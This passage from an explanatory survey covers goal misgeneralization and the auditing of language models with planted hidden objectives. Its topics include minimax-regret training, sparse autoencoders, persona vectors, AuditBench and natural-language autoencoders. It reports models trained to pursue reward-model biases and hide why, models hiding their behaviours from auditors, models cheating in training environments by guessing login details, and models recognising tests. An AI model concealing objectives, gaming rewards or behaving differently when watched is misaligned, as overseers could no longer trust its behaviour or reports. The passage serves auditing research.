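| Red cross, then red diamond | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

After both stages, cross keeps its value from the first stage. Red is worth more than it would be after training on the diamond alone, and diamond is worth less, because red already supplied part of the target. If blue has no value, this agent would choose a blue cross over a blue diamond 79% of the time, even though it was most recently trained to find a diamond.

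The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the attempts in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.3% and 71.7%, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 87.1% and 78.6%, so order adds little.

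Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the data they had used to fit the model. The model does not seem to overfit, because its loss was almost the same on training histories left out of the fitting (0.153) as on those included (0.151). Guessing at random would give a loss of 0.368, and using separate scores for every object and agent would give 0.092. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than guessing.

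This approach could give a very early warning, because once the model is fitted, it needs only a description of the planned training. However, fitting the model took about 8 million test runs on similar agents. Brown and Young also used only one network design, one type of game and one training run for each history, and nobody has shown that the fitted numbers would apply to a different kind of agent.

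### Searching for revealing levels during training

The CoinRun problem went away when enough training levels had the coin elsewhere, but Langosco and colleagues knew which levels to add because they knew the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried to find such levels automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can do badly at the intended goal. These levels correspond to bias-conflicting examples for a classifier.

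Ordinary training provably can produce an agent with a proxy goal when distinguishing levels, where the proxy and intended goals require different behavior, are rare. Suppose reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training levels. An agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this agent.

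The alternative uses regret, which for each level is

regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent achieves.

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere. Minimax-regret training repeatedly selects the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. An agent that always acts optimally has zero regret on every level. If training gets within ε of this ideal under the worst possible choice of levels, the agent's regret is at most ε on any level, including any it meets after training.

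Real training methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several in three grid games. When levels were drawn at random, agents in two of the games learned the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour at 1%. The best method stored levels with high regret, made small random changes to them, and used a separate program to calculate the best achievable reward exactly. It worked well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 0.001%.

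Developers usually have to estimate the best achievable reward, and the estimate can hide the problem. The practical version of the method used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level as its estimate. If an agent has never succeeded on a distinguishing level, its best and current rewards are both low, so its estimated regret is low. In the game with keys and chests, where success by chance is unlikely, the method that changes levels did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. The methods also fail if there are no distinguishing levels, as in the original CoinRun training, unless random changes to the levels can create some.

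Minimax-regret training uses only the agent's rewards, not its activations, and it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a correct reward in unusual levels. This is easy to provide in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But if the designers overlooked an unusual situation and the reward there was wrong, a search for high regret could select that situation repeatedly and train the agent on the mistake.

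## Language models trained with a known hidden bias

Researchers have planted biases in language models, as others have in image classifiers, and asked people or AI agents to find them without telling them what the biases were. In the largest of these tests, every auditor had the same models and budget, so tools that read activations can be compared directly with tools that use only a model's outputs. An earlier experiment tested whether people who read a classifier's internal features could remove a bias when the data contained no exceptions to it.

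### Professors and nurses

Individual units in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. People name the features only afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate them.

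Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then built a classifier on that model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. For each feature, the team estimated

effect = loss with the feature set to zero − normal loss,

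and found 67 features that mattered. They read the texts that activated each feature most and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task, such as those that promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero.

The table shows accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of all four groups. The third and fourth columns follow from the published accuracies for profession and gender.

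| Classifier | All | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99% | 25% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 93% | 85% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 95% | 91% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 93% | 84% | 62.9% |
| 55 single units removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 99% | 52% | 41.5% |
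| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92% | 94% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was about 99% accurate on the kinds of people in its training data, so an internal test would have raised no concern. Choosing features by human judgment worked as well as choosing them with the help of the balanced data, and worked better for the group with the lowest accuracy. Human judgment failed when applied to single units, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

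The researchers planted the gender bias themselves and knew what to look for, so the experiment does not test their claim that the method works when nobody knows what the shortcut is. A tester who suspected gender would need only three biographies of female professors or male nurses to have a 98.5% chance of seeing a mistake.

Marks and colleagues developed the method for cases where such examples may not exist. In some datasets, such as the hospital X-rays, each class comes from a different source. Marks and colleagues also mention language models trained on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may coincide throughout training. The model could then learn approval as a proxy goal, and no training example would distinguish it from the intended one.

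### Screening data before training

Internal directions can also help check training data before a model learns from it. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a language model's activation space that correspond to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can find such a direction from a written description of the trait alone. The uses it lists include screening data, monitoring a model, and adding the vector during training so that training shifts the model less in that direction.

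The logic of a screen is simple. Let v be the direction for flattery, h the activations for an answer in the new training data, and g the activations for the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. The average of

(h − g) · v / ‖v‖

over the dataset estimates how far the new answers lie from the model's present behaviour in the direction of flattery. A large positive value is a reason to look at the examples that contribute most. Counting labels could not give this warning, because nobody labels ordinary answers for flattery. But someone has to name the trait first, as with a linear probe. A high score also does not prove that training will change the model, which one can check by training a copy on a sample of the data.

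### A model that exploited its grader

The best-known blind audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers intended the altered Claude to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want that.

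*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers planted a hidden bias in a language model. They first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

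In 2025, Marks and another group of colleagues asked human teams to find the model's hidden objective. Three of the four succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to the training data. When AI agents later repeated the task, they succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been useful mainly for searching the data for text that revealed the objective.

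An ordinary search can do the same job. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could find the objective without any training data. Their tool, a natural-language autoencoder, replaces the dictionary of features with English. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under examination. A verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a short description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h. The measure of success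 is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always answering with the mean would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, so the team first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries by another Claude model and then penalised it for drifting away from that style.

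Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor tried to find the hidden objective of an altered Claude. The auditor could talk to the model and use various tools. Without access to training data, auditors found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the paper's new tool, which describes a model's activations in words. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

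This is good evidence that activations can reveal something that conversation rarely does, but the test favoured the new tool in several ways:

- To win, an auditor had to show that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. An auditor could list dozens of odd behaviours correctly and still lose. The new tool did not significantly increase the number of behaviours found.
- The team read activations from a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
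- The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had itself learned from the invented documents. Its descriptions might draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation in front of it.

The last point matters less to an auditor who only wants a lead. Auditors can also partly make up for the low success rate by repeating an automated audit. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success, but someone then has to recognise the correct report among eight or nine wrong ones.

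### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on one altered model cannot establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a milder and a stronger version of this training, which gave 56 models.

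The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Each configuration had 16 attempts at each model.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
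| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening the auditor supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only model outputs. The five tools that use model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Agents with the honesty tool wasted time on false leads because the altered models often reported faults they did not have.

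Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. On one of the easiest models, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 when features for AI governance and criticism of government guided its questions. But it found the scepticism in 15 attempts with each of two output-only tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, a clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

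The output-only tools lead partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because these models readily write similar text. A developer whose model has learned a bias by accident is unlikely to have trained it on descriptions of that bias. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

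The internal tools, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, were also limited to activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the helper models wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent. A behaviour that appears only in certain conversations may leave little trace in activations from general prompts. Nobody has reported how well the internal tools would perform with the same variety of prompts.

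*AuditBench* does not report a false alarm rate. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise the agent for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer internal traces than a bias that develops gradually, so the results could overstate how well internal tools work on natural biases.

### Faults in the training of released models

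Developers now use tools to examine the internals of models they intend to release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, lists activation oracles and attribution graphs among the methods the company tried. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the model's answer.

The clearest case of a model's internal representations leading to a fault in its training data comes from an early version of this model, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations with a natural-language autoencoder. Its descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user's only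 obvious cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when that word was replaced with "champagne".

The team suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's native language from faint cues, a shortcut that made sense only for the faulty data.

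In this case, the model's behaviour revealed the problem, and its activations suggested the cause. A program that compared the language of each question with the language of its answer could have found the faulty examples before training. The autoencoder also helped trace another fault, in which the model kept writing a wrong answer to a mathematics problem even though its own calculations gave the right one. The researchers investigating that fault already suspected that the training data contained wrong answers.

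In a later case, Anthropic found a training fault from its models' behaviour alone. According to the company's account, quoted in the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, it noticed the models cheating on computer tasks and then audited every training environment for such tasks. About half either rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. Some had rewarded guessing login details, and the habit had spread to other situations. Earlier models had not been able to find these openings, and Anthropic had not checked again with more capable ones. A check of training data or environments can therefore go out of date even if the data and environments stay the same.

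Internal tools have a clearer advantage when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the autoencoder's descriptions indicated such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model never mentioned this recognition in writing during the destructive-actions test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. If those effects grow, good results on a behavioural test will be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use.

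These percentages are not reliable as absolute measures. In one test where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, the autoencoder detected the suspicion less often than reading the text did, probably because the team sampled only 50 positions in each long answer.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than specific claims, and that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. They recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

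Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first claim alone. An auditor cares about the second claim, but training rewards it only if it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

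A false explanation can score almost as well as a true one. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 10 for the topic of bad news and 1 for a decision to soften it, and that the mean activation is zero. A description with the right topic but the opposite decision would give (10, −1). The squared error is 4 and the activation's squared length is 101, so the false description still scores 0.96. Real autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8, so an error of this size could easily go unnoticed. Training does favour the true description slightly in this example, but improving the topic would raise the score far more.

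An experiment from the same month fits this argument. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released autoencoder's reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The reconstructor favored the true description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was fluent and differed only in one false claim, it favored the true description just 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing. The false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about a model's intentions are probably harder to check.

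The two halves of an autoencoder could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the truth was known. It does not seem to have happened much in the larger autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found that rewording had little effect.

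Šekrst and Geld suggest using the autoencoder to test a doubtful clause in a description. The researcher edits the clause, reconstructs a vector from each version of the description, adds the difference between the vectors to the model's activations, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the clause is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this with a model that gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made the model give odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the model's choice, but object that it might represent the written instruction rather than a belief about the reward.

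It also matters whether a description of a model's activations reveals more than the conversation itself. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests where the activations may contain information that the model does not give when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. As a control, the researchers ask the model the same question in 32 different ways, giving it either the essay or the descriptions of its activations.

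Šekrst and Geld conclude that auditors lack independent checks where they need them most, because the correct answer is known only when the objective was planted. This is a serious problem for claims about what a model intends, but less serious for dataset bias, because the developer has the data. Once the descriptions had suggested mistranslated examples, the team was able to find them in the data.
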